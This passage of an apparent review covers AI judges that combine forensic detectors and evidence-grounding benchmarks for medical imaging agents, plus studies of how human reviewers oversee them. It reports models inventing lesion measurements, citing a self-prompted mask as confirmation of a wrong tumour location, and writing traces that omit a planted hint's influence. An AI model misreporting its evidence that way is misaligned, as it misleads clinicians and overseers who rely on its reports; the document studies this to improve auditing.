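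Replacing only the judge, from Gemma to GPT-5, had a much larger effect. The share of authentic images cleared rose by 35 points, far more than chance would explain, but missed manipulations also rose from 5 to 14. The prompt tells the judge to treat a positive from one detector as a likely false alarm when the other detectors of the same scope find nothing, and a real edit that only one detector picks up produces the same pattern.

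The study didn't test GPT-5 with the image alone, so it doesn't show how much the judge relied on the detectors. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on other images. Without tools, GPT-5 recognised 96.3% of authentic images but only 21.9% of generated and 15.1% of edited ones. Its success as a judge may therefore come partly from a tendency to answer "authentic", while the detectors probably accounted for most of the fakes it correctly flagged. GPT-4o scored almost the same without tools, but as a judge it recognised only 28% of authentic images. It seems to have followed the detectors, much like the over-trusting models in the previous section.

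### Why naming the right detector has its own score

A system can reach the right verdict by trusting the wrong specialist. In the face-swap case, RADAR and NFA-ViT both reported inpainting with scores of at least 0.99. A judge that relied on them would have correctly called the picture manipulated but described an edit that never happened. An investigator using that explanation would look for the wrong evidence, and the same mistake could produce a false alarm on an authentic portrait.

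Li and colleagues count the detector a judge names as correct only if its scope includes the actual manipulation, and they count missed manipulations as failures. The GPT-5 judge correctly flagged 86 of the 100 manipulated images. It named a suitable detector for 72 of them and the wrong one for the other 14.

A system that named TruFor every time would score 60% on this measure, because TruFor's scope includes three of the five kinds of manipulation. That is about the same as fusion (61%) and the GPT-4o version (63%). A fairer test would score each kind of manipulation separately.

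### What the accuracy means when few images are manipulated

Half of the unfamiliar test images were manipulated, but a newsroom or a website may receive far fewer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are manipulated. The best system would catch 86 of the 100, but it would also flag 18% of the 9,900 authentic images:

9,900 × 0.18 = 1,782

Only 86 of its 1,868 alarms (4.6%) would be right. The full framework with Gemma as the judge would catch nine more manipulated images but raise 5,247 false alarms. At this rate of manipulation, a system that catches 86% of manipulated images would have to clear about 99.1% of authentic ones for half of its alarms to be right.

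The small test adds to the uncertainty. With 82 of 100 authentic images cleared, the 95% confidence interval for the clearance rate runs from about 73% to 88%, so the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from 3% to 7%. Even a perfect result on 100 authentic images could not confirm a clearance rate of 99.1%. A team that expects few manipulations needs thousands of authentic test images from its own sources.

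The system would be more reliable when clearing images. Of the 8,132 it would clear, only 14 would be manipulated. It could therefore reduce the number of images that need a closer look, but it could not justify accusing whoever supplied a picture.

All these figures also depend on the assumption that each image contains at most one kind of manipulation. The judge's prompt includes this as a rule, so if a face detector and a splicing detector both report a manipulation, the judge has to treat the reports as conflicting. But both would be correct if someone had swapped a face and also pasted a new object into the background. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) notes that realistic forgeries can require several modifications, each leaving its own trace. The compatibility table of Fontani and colleagues can allow for such combinations, and a judge's prompt could too.

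### Training a model to choose among forensic tools

Li and colleagues' framework needs no training, but Zhu and colleagues trained their central model, the small open-weight Qwen3-VL-4B, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 images labelled only "real" or "fake". The model can call four detectors, each with a card that describes its strengths, its weaknesses and when to prefer it in a conflict. If the detectors' outputs conflict or show low confidence, the model can call another detector. The table gives average balanced accuracy on three unfamiliar sets of images.

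| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| EvoGuard | 92.7 |
| Best single detector (MIRROR) | 92.0 |
| Weighted majority vote | 91.1 |
| EvoGuard, all four detectors every time | 89.9 |
| EvoGuard without the descriptions of detectors | 86.7 |
| EvoGuard without training | 76.2 |

Training improved this small model by more than 16 points, but the whole system beat its best detector by only 0.7 points. The gain was larger without MIRROR, when the system reached 80.7% and the best of the other three detectors reached 75.8%. Voting also works much better here than fusion did for Li and colleagues, because all four detectors perform the same task. When detectors have different scopes, most may be irrelevant to a given image, so a majority vote means little.

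Zhang and colleagues' ForenAgent almost entirely avoids conflicting verdicts among its tools because the central model interprets their results. The 12 forensic tools are filters and measurements that bring out noise patterns, edges or traces of repeated compression. The central model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first learned from GPT-4.1's successful attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for answering correctly and for scanning the whole image first, then cropping a suspicious region, then running another forensic tool on the crop.

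ForenAgent sorted images into authentic, generated and edited with 89.5% accuracy. The same base model scored 79.7% after training on the same images without tools, so the tools and the practice in using them added almost ten points. When GPT-4.1 received the tools without training, its recognition of edited images rose from 13.0% to 65.7%, but its recognition of authentic ones fell from 95.9% to 70.4%. ForenAgent recognized 83.7% of edited images and 95.3% of authentic ones.

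Those results are for images from the same generators as its training data. On another dataset, its accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 72.9% for the base model trained without tools. Even on familiar images, it wrongly flags 4.7% of authentic ones, which would produce about 465 false alarms in the example above. With at most 100 manipulated images to find, fewer than one in five alarms would be correct.

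### When to leave the question open

The judge in Li and colleagues' framework must answer true or false, even if the remaining evidence is contradictory. A third answer, "undetermined", would be easy to add, but it is harder to decide when the judge should use it.

Numerical fusion offers two signals. The first is the gap between the belief that the image was manipulated and the belief that it was not. Fontani and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum gap. If that minimum were 0.3, the example with one weak tool would pass with a gap of 0.68, and the one with two equally reliable tools would fail with a gap of zero. The second signal is *K*. Fontani and colleagues note that a very high value may mean the image violates the assumptions of one or more tools, so a system should store *K* before the rescaling hides it.

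A judge that reads tool cards has no such numbers, but a developer can give it explicit rules:

| After the auditors have finished | Suitable result |
|---|---|
| No detector is left whose scope fits the image | Undetermined, with the missing scope named |
| Detectors of the same scope disagree, and the image offers no reason to discount either side | Undetermined, with both outputs reported |
| Detectors of different scopes both report a clear manipulation | Check for two edits before choosing one |
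| All relevant detectors are silent | "No manipulation found" among the kinds tested, instead of "authentic" |

The judge would still decide the zebra case under the second rule, because the stripes were a specific reason to doubt RADAR. Without such a reason, choosing the more confident detector would be a mistake, since RADAR gave its maximum score to both the zebras and the cow.

A team should test these rules on labelled images and report both how many cases the system leaves open and how often it is right on the rest. Abstaining can't make up for a high false-alarm rate by itself. In the example of 10,000 images, suppose a rule changed 1,200 of the 1,782 false alarms, and only ten of the correct ones, to "undetermined". The system would still raise 658 alarms, of which 76, or about 12%, would be right, and a person would have to examine another 1,210 open cases.

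## Tying the answer to evidence a person can check

A forensic system that mistakes a face swap for inpainting can still be right to call the picture a fake. In the same way, a medical system can name the right diagnosis and give the coordinates of healthy tissue. Someone who has to act on the answer needs to know which of these claims a test has checked:

| Claim | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
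| The answer is correct | The tumour is in the left upper lobe | Compare it with the known answer |
| The answer and its evidence are both correct | The reported point lies inside that tumour | Also compare the point with an expert's outline |
| The explanation reflects how the system reached the answer | The system chose that lobe because of the mask it cites | Change the mask or plant a hint, then see what happens to the answer and the explanation |

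Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean either that the evidence is correct or that the explanation reflects how the system actually reached its answer, so a published faithfulness score means little without its definition.

### How MedFlowBench scores evidence

*MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can support their answers with correct evidence from complete medical studies. In MedFlowBench, the central model gets a whole scan in 3D Slicer, a program for viewing scans, or a whole microscope slide in QuPath, a similar program for tissue. The model has up to 20 rounds of tool calls to find the relevant place, whereas many medical benchmarks supply a slice that someone has already chosen. The 1,459 cases cover brain tumour diagnosis, response to brain tumour treatment, lung cancer, breast tissue and lymph nodes.

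The MedOpenClaw software connects the model to these viewers. It offers a fixed list of operations, such as scrolling, changing the contrast or converting a point on the screen into the scan's coordinates. For every call, it stores the arguments, the viewer's resulting state and any files produced. It blocks the Python console built into 3D Slicer, partly because arbitrary code would be harder to audit.

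Each case gets two scores. The *task score* measures the answer alone. The *strict score* equals the task score if the evidence passes a fixed check, and is zero otherwise. For lung cancer, the model answers five multiple-choice questions about a pair of PET and CT scans: the tumour's lobe, two measures of its stage, its cell type and its grade. It must also report three slice positions, one for each viewing direction, and a point inside the tumour. An ordinary program compares these with an outline of the tumour that the model can't access. A model with four right answers gets a task score of 0.8. Its strict score is also 0.8 if its evidence passes, but zero if its point misses the tumour.

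The table gives the task score followed by the strict score.

| Model | Brain tumour diagnosis | Treatment response | Lung PET/CT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.04 | 0.55 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.43 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.10 |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical VLM | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.00 |

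GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on answers, but Gemini leads on evidence. However, the averages combine checks of very different difficulty. For brain tumour diagnosis, any slices that cross the tumour pass the check, and the tumours are usually easy to see. The check for treatment response requires only yes-or-no statements about the lesions, with no location.

### Why GPT-5.5 lost nearly all of its lung score

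GPT-5.5 named the correct lobe in 50% of the lung cases but gave a point inside the tumour in only 7%, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses. It also got the cell type right in 62% of cases, although pathologists normally determine that from tissue. A model can get some of these cases right by choosing common cancers.

The viewer was also an obstacle. In another test, GPT-5.5 received each study as a single sheet of small slices, with no viewer. Its task score barely changed, at 0.54, but its strict score rose to 0.13 and the share of points inside the tumour rose to 23%. At least part of the original failure therefore came from operating the software or reporting coordinates. The strict score can't separate those errors from failing to find the tumour, though either would send a doctor who follows the coordinates to the wrong place.

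### One-call and multi-step tools

MedFlowBench also tests whether more tools, such as VISTA3D, would close the gap. VISTA3D is a model that can segment a lung tumour in a single call. The table shows results on lung PET/CT with and without access to VISTA3D.

| Central model | Points inside the tumour (%) | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 → 50 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 → 48 | 0.14 → 0.22 |
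| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 → 36 | 0.01 → 0.01 |

The tool clearly helped all three models locate tumours, but only one got a better strict score. More than a third of Qwen's points were inside the tumour, so nearly all of those cases must have failed on the slice positions. That is odd, because if the lung check accepts any slice that crosses the tumour, as the brain check does, the three coordinates of a correct point are already valid slice positions. A wrapper could copy them into the evidence fields so that the model, which evidently gets this step wrong, doesn't have to.

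Tools that take several steps did less well. *Registration* aligns two scans so that the same spot in the brain has the same coordinates in both. The model has to calculate the alignment, apply it to the later scan and display the two scans together. With registration available, the two Gemini models' strict scores on treatment response did not change, and their task scores fell slightly. Qwen's strict score rose from 0.13 to 0.21, which is about 11 more of the 139 cases.

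The researchers then ran one registration case ten times with identical settings, and only three runs completed the expected sequence. Some runs never displayed the aligned scans, and others displayed a later scan that had not been aligned. In ten runs of a segmentation case, some masks covered large areas of healthy brain, others resembled a tumour, and two runs produced no mask. A builder can avoid much of this variation by putting the registration steps into one tested program that the model starts with a single call.

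### A segmentation that confirmed a wrong guess

One lung case in MedFlowBench shows how a system can produce convincing evidence for a mistake. The tumour was in the left upper lobe. The model first ran VISTA3D to find any lung tumour, without specifying a location, and the centre of the returned mask was less than 2 mm from the centre of the expert's outline.

The model discarded this mask, moved to a different slice, picked a point by eye and converted it into scan coordinates. The point was on the other side of the body, about 21 cm from the tumour. The model called VISTA3D again with this point as a prompt, and the tool returned a mask centred about 3 mm from the point. In its final answer, the model placed the tumour in the right lower lobe and cited the second mask's position as evidence. Only one of the five answers was right, so the task score was 0.2 and the strict score was zero.

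The tool searched where the model directed it, so the second mask isn't independent confirmation, even though the lobe, the coordinates and the mask all appear to agree to someone who reads only the result. The trace also contains the first mask, so a simple rule could have flagged that the two lung tumour masks were 21 cm apart and sent the case to a person.

In another case, the model invented its measurements, none of which came from a measuring tool. It drew the same box on the screen over two brain scans taken weeks apart and converted the box into scan coordinates. It reported that a lesion had grown from 13.5 × 12.3 mm to 18.3 × 19.9 mm, an increase of 119% in the product of the diameters, and concluded that the disease was progressing. The correct label was partial response, meaning the tumour had shrunk. A system could block such numbers by requiring the answer to cite the tool call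 that produced each measurement.

### Right answers from the wrong crop

Models can also answer questions about photographs correctly without zooming in on the relevant part. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that zoom in on parts of a large picture to find a small object. They gave each crop to GPT-4o along with the question and asked whether it clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They counted an example as faithful if at least one crop did. On V\*, a benchmark of such searches, only 57% of correct answers from DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner were faithful by this measure.

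This measure counts correct evidence whether or not the model relied on it. It is also lenient, since a crop of the dog alone is enough for a question about whether a dog is left of a bicycle. A correct answer without a relevant crop isn't necessarily a lucky guess, because the model also has the whole photograph.

Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer, or the answer plus any tool call, as MedVistaGym's reward does. Their own model, CodeV, earns a reward for each useful crop:

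*R* = *λ*(answer) × *r*(answer) + *λ*(tool) × *r*(tool)

Here *r*(answer) measures whether the answer is right, and *r*(tool) is the average score of the tool outputs. Another VLM scores each output, seeing only the question and that output, so persuasive reasoning can't influence it. The answer always has the larger weight. Suppose the answer has weight 1 and the tool score has weight 0.5, and each crop scores 1 if it is useful and 0 if not. A right answer with one useful crop out of two earns 1.25, and a right answer with two useless crops earns 1.

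The table gives percentages of all questions. HRBench-8K uses much larger pictures than V\*.

| Model | V\*: correct | V\*: correct, with a relevant crop | HRBench-8K: correct | HRBench-8K: correct, with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

Training improved the evidence without lowering accuracy. But on the largest pictures, fewer than one in five of CodeV's correct answers came with a relevant crop.

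*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies this check during normal use as well as training. A second session of the same model judges each crop. If it finds the crop useful, the central model receives the crop and the verdict. If not, the central model receives only the verdict and the reason, so it can try a different region. The same verdicts determine the tool reward during training.

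Of the model's correct answers on HRBench-8K that used a tool image, 53.1% had a useful one, compared with 4.6% for a version trained without either use of the verdicts. These percentages leave out answers given without a tool image, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The design also uses the same model to answer and to judge, which carries the risk described earlier that a model will accept its own mistakes. Replacing the judge with a much larger model raised the 53.1% only to 56.2%, so self-judging made little difference in this test. That may not hold for checking a diagnosis, which is much harder than deciding whether a crop contains a named object.

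### Whether the crop affected the answer

A relevant crop may still not influence the answer. Hou and colleagues tested this by corrupting every image that the tools returned, for example by replacing it with noise or an unrelated part of the photograph. CodeV's original crops were usually correct evidence, but corrupting them changed its final answer on only 8–10% of the V\* questions, while its written reasoning changed on 79–90%. The model often switched to another method, such as answering directly.

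Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, measured the effect of a single crop. Let *g* be the probability a model gives to the right option minus the probability it gives to the most likely wrong one. The researchers kept everything before the crop the same and compared the real crop with one from a random part of the picture:

visual evidence gain = *g*(after the real crop) − *g*(after the random crop)

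For DeepEyes, the real crop raised *g* by an average of 0.412, and a random crop raised it by 0.359. The content of the crop contributed only about 0.05, and the rest of the increase came with making a call at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop raised *g* by 0.200 and the random crop by 0.001, so nearly all of the increase came from the content.

The researchers also sorted whole runs on V\*. The model called a tool but the returned images made no real difference in 73% of DeepEyes's runs, 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 35% of those from a third model, Mini-o3. This group includes runs in which the model was almost certain before its first call, so even a perfect crop could add little. Such a call is more wasteful than deceptive, but a trace that presents the crop as the reason for the answer will still mislead readers.

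These results cover open models and cropping tools. The CT benchmark's test without the measuring tool suggests that measurements probably have more influence than crops. A team can check its own system by replacing one tool output with the output from another case and seeing whether the claim based on it changes. Replacing every output at once is harder to interpret. When Wang, Peng and colleagues did that, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, partly because the model often detected the mismatch and kept requesting new crops until it reached the call limit.

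### RadAgent and planted hints

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes chest CT reports with a trace for doctors to inspect. CT-Chat, a VLM for three-dimensional scans, writes a first draft. The central model, a text-only language model with 14 billion parameters, then works through a nine-part checklist that a radiologist reviewed. It has ten tools, including segmentation, a disease classifier and programs that select slices. As it works, it records each finding on a *scratchpad* and links it to the tool result that supports it.

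The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to follow the checklist, rewarding both the quality of the report and a coherent sequence of tool calls. Without the reward for the sequence, the model stopped following the checklist and its calls became less coherent.

The table compares the finished reports with CT-Chat's own. Macro-F1 gives 18 conditions equal weight, and micro-F1 gives more weight to common ones.

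| Measure | RadAgent compared with CT-Chat |
|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 5.8 points higher (35.4% in relative terms) |
| Micro-F1 | 5.1 points higher (18.6% in relative terms) |
| Robustness to false hints | 83.7% against 58.9% |
| Acknowledgement of hints | 37.0% against 0.0% |

The relative gains imply scores of only about 22 and 33 out of 100, so the reports still contain many errors. The main comparison is with CT-Chat alone, not with the disease classifier, which covers 18 chest conditions by itself.

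For the last two rows, Roschewitz and colleagues added a true or false hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". *Robustness* is the share of originally correct findings that stayed correct after a false hint. They measured *faithfulness* among the findings that changed to match a hint, as the share for which the report or the trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

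RadAgent was much harder to mislead than CT-Chat. But when a hint did change a finding, RadAgent's trace acknowledged this only 37.0% of the time. Roschewitz and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound, because the language model that looked for acknowledgements made some mistakes. CT-Chat's acknowledgement rate of zero is a weak baseline, since it produces only a report, and a radiology report has no obvious place to mention a user's suggestion.

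RadAgent's trace should be easier to audit than most, because its central model is text-only and gets all its information about the scan from the tools. A VLM that receives the image can base an answer on visual details that no tool call records. But RadAgent's trace still often left out the reason for a changed finding.

### What a complete trace leaves open

A complete trace shows which calls ran and what they returned, but not whether the results were right. In the lung case, the log contained every step, and both the good mask and the bad one came from calls that ran normally. Only the expert's outline revealed which mask was wrong. The central model's written reasoning between calls is weaker evidence than the log, because the model may leave out what influenced the answer.

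Developers often call their systems auditable without testing whether they are. *RadAgents* (2025) describes a chest X-ray system, different from RadAgent, that keeps detailed logs of segmentations, measurements, similar cases and reasons. The system does well in the main results, which cover its answers and reports but not whether the logged evidence supports them.

A trace is still necessary for finding out what went wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model review OpenVLHarness's failures, it had to decide whether each tool output was useful for the question and whether it was correct. If the question is about the spleen, a perfect outline of the liver is useless, and an outline of the spleen is useful but still wrong if it is too large. The model was also told to quote the record for every judgement, which is possible only if the record contains the tool outputs.

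### What a usable record must contain

RSure-Agent's process evidence covers much of what a record needs about each tool. The failures above show what else to store:

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The request exactly as the central model received it, including hints and earlier findings | A suggestion can change a finding without appearing in the explanation |
| Both the call the model requested and the call that ran, with the tool's version and the source image | In one MedFlowBench case, the model requested the alignment for one type of MRI image and the software applied another |
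| The original output and the form in which the central model received it | A wrong mask and a badly drawn overlay need different repairs |
| The origin of every point or box in a call | A mask prompted by the model's own guess can't confirm that guess |
| Rejected outputs, with the reason for each rejection | The discarded mask may have been the right one |
| For each claim in the answer, the call that supports it, or a note that no tool did | Invented measurements stand out |
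| The slice, coordinates or outline in the original image | A person can open the image at that place and look |
| Failed calls, missing data and areas that no tool examined | "Nothing found" may mean that nobody looked |

Ordinary code should fill in most of these fields, because a central model can miscopy a coordinate or cite the wrong call. The answer can then come with a short list of claims, each linked to its place in the image, since reviewers may not read much more than that. The full log stays available for investigations.

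To measure how often the evidence is right, a team needs expert outlines for a sample of its own cases and a fixed check like MedFlowBench's. The sample doesn't have to be huge, but if the evidence passes in 80 of 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

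## Human oversight when one model combines the evidence

A complete record helps only if a reviewer checks the right part before acting. The reviewer usually starts with the combined answer, such as "no clot in the lungs". That answer may be based on a clot detector that examined the whole scan, or on the central model's own impression after the detector failed to run. A reviewer who sees only the answer can't tell which specialist tool it is based on, if any.

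Approving the parts separately isn't enough, because testing the clot detector alone doesn't show how the central model picks the scan, decides whether to run the detector and turns its score into a sentence. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, cites a Stanford study in which a diagnostic system built from the best agent for each subtask reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a system of weaker agents that worked together better.

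Mathematical proofs about a specialist tool have the same limit. Engineers can prove that an image model's output stays the same across a defined range of brightness, noise or rotation. In AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a news report from a Royal College of Radiologists conference, a researcher who develops such proofs explained that the method doesn't work for agents because they fetch outside data and behave differently from one run to the next.

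### How often wrong advice misleads doctors

The largest effect comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show how much wrong advice can sway a reader, but not how often this happens in practice, because a real product with so many errors would probably lose its users' trust.

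AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The group given the original recommendations scored 84.9%. The group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

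Advice also shifts numerical estimates, which matters for systems that measure things. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate.

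The AI's advice improved the estimates overall, but experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these reversals larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's number, but it didn't make them more common.

Reviewers don't always over-trust AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI rather than a person. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from AI help with chest X-rays, because they gave the AI too little weight. A team therefore has to measure both over-trust and under-trust among its reviewers.

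### When explanations and traces help

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of these formats or to no AI, and each diagnosed 20 cases with images. The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

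| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75 | +5.0 | 30.6 |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65 (first on the list) | +2.5 | 80.0 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | +12.2 | 30.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors spot errors. The last column supports this conclusion only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who got a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice just as rarely. Step-by-step reasoning may also have done better partly because its advice was right more often. At 80% accuracy, GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, so a single persuasive mistake could change these findings.

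Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks up dermatology sources and cites them. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

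In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where one seemed to. These counts are small, and a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it.

Their behaviour was still fairly sensible, since answers with a supporting source were correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% of the others. But because most answers had support, many of the wrong ones did too. The published percentages imply 24 wrong answers among the 192 questions that three physicians rated, and 11 of those had a source that most raters considered supportive. A linked mask or measurement probably works the same way, justifying more trust on average but making the remaining errors harder to catch.

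Visible tool use also increases trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed three physicians the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model on 315 cases, with and without tools. The physicians preferred the version with tools 84.1% of the time. They also ranked the final answers and sometimes put a wrong one first. They had to put some answer first even if all were wrong, so the rankings probably overstate how often they would have acted on a mistake. The study measured the physicians' trust but did not test whether seeing the reasoning helped them decide correctly.

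Better displays of the trace have so far saved people time but not prevented mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error than with the old display. In an earlier round, participants found errors least often when shown a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

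According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Most of these results fit that principle. A radiologist can see in seconds whether an outline follows the edge of a liver tumour, but nobody can check by eye whether a tissue slide indicates a certain mutation, however well the system explains its score. The reviewer then needs a second test, such as sequencing, and a longer explanation may only make the reviewer more confident.

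### Reviews that pass the visible checks

The closest analogue to a silent error in an imaging tool comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

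Participants' confidence was thus nearly useless as a warning, but the time they spent on a task was informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is time spent repairing the defect.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, but the result suggests that reviewers who see long runs of correct answers will become less alert. A team can counter this by mixing known errors into the queue, which also measures how many errors its reviewers catch.

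The layout of the review screen also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If accepting a mask takes one click and redrawing it takes two minutes, reviewers will accept many poor masks. A button that rejects the mask and sends the case on would make rejecting a mask as easy as accepting it.

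Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. The pathology review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends this independent first reading, along with overlays that the reader can switch off and a record of every disagreement. However, the first reading uses up most of the time the AI saves, so few departments could do it for every case.

### The case for letting the system decide

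Review takes time and can make a good system worse. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares a fracture detector with radiologists who could use it as they saw fit. The detector alone found 93.5% of fractures. The radiologists found fewer, 90.0%, mostly because they overlooked or dismissed some of its correct findings. They also raised fewer false alarms, and accuracy per patient was 96.5% for both, so their review changed the kind of error without reducing the total.

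The gap is larger for language models. In a trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* also cites, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors scored 76% with its help and 74% without. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Both studies used short written cases prepared in advance, which leave out much of what doctors contribute, such as examining the patient or noticing that a scan belongs to someone else.

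Data from daily practice are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for lung clots at a large US health system. The radiologists rejected 30% of an AI detector's alerts in their first year with it and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or stopped questioning them. Comparing the rejected and accepted alerts with later confirmed diagnoses would help show which happened. Death rates were roughly unchanged, but a modest change in missed clots would take a long time to show up in them.

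Some radiologists still rejected half of the alerts after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Having a radiologist review every case is therefore a very different safeguard depending on who is on duty.

Health services already use such systems without fully reviewing everything they do. *Beyond autonomy* describes ChestLink, a European-certified product that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and has a sensitivity of 99.9%. In Finland, a platform handles scheduling and consent by itself, according to AuntMinnieEurope, but in Portugal nurses review the decisions of an agent that has triaged more than 40,000 callers to a health line. A wrong appointment is easier to correct than a missed heart attack, so it makes sense to review triage more closely than scheduling.

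### When to pass a case to a person

That intuition can be turned into a rule. Let *p* be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a review. If reviewers catch every error and add none, the system should pass a case to a person when

*p* × *C* > *R*

Take a hypothetical clinic where an error costs 50 times as much as a review. The threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Suppose that 900 of its 1,000 cases have a 0.5% chance of error and the other 100 have a 10% chance. With a review as the unit of cost, the options compare as follows:

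| Policy | Reviews | Expected errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 14.5 | 725 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review cases above 2% | 100 | 4.5 | 325 |

The saving depends on calibrated confidence. If the true error rate among those 900 cases were 4% instead of the stated 0.5%, the third policy would leave 36 errors and cost 1,900, almost twice as much as reviewing everything. The system would send no more cases to a person than before, so its output would not reveal the higher error rate.

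The earlier results on VLMs' stated confidence suggest that it is a poor basis for the rule. A team can instead group labelled cases by observable features, such as the type of scan, which specialists ran and whether they agreed, and count the errors in each group. If a group of 150 cases contains no errors, the team can be about 95% sure that the true error rate is below 2%. With one error, it needs about 240 cases to be equally sure. Answers that the system leaves open because its specialists disagree should go to a person, whatever their score.

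Real reviewers miss errors and spoil correct answers. If they correct a share *d* of the wrong answers and spoil a share *h* of the right ones, a review is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *R* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *C*

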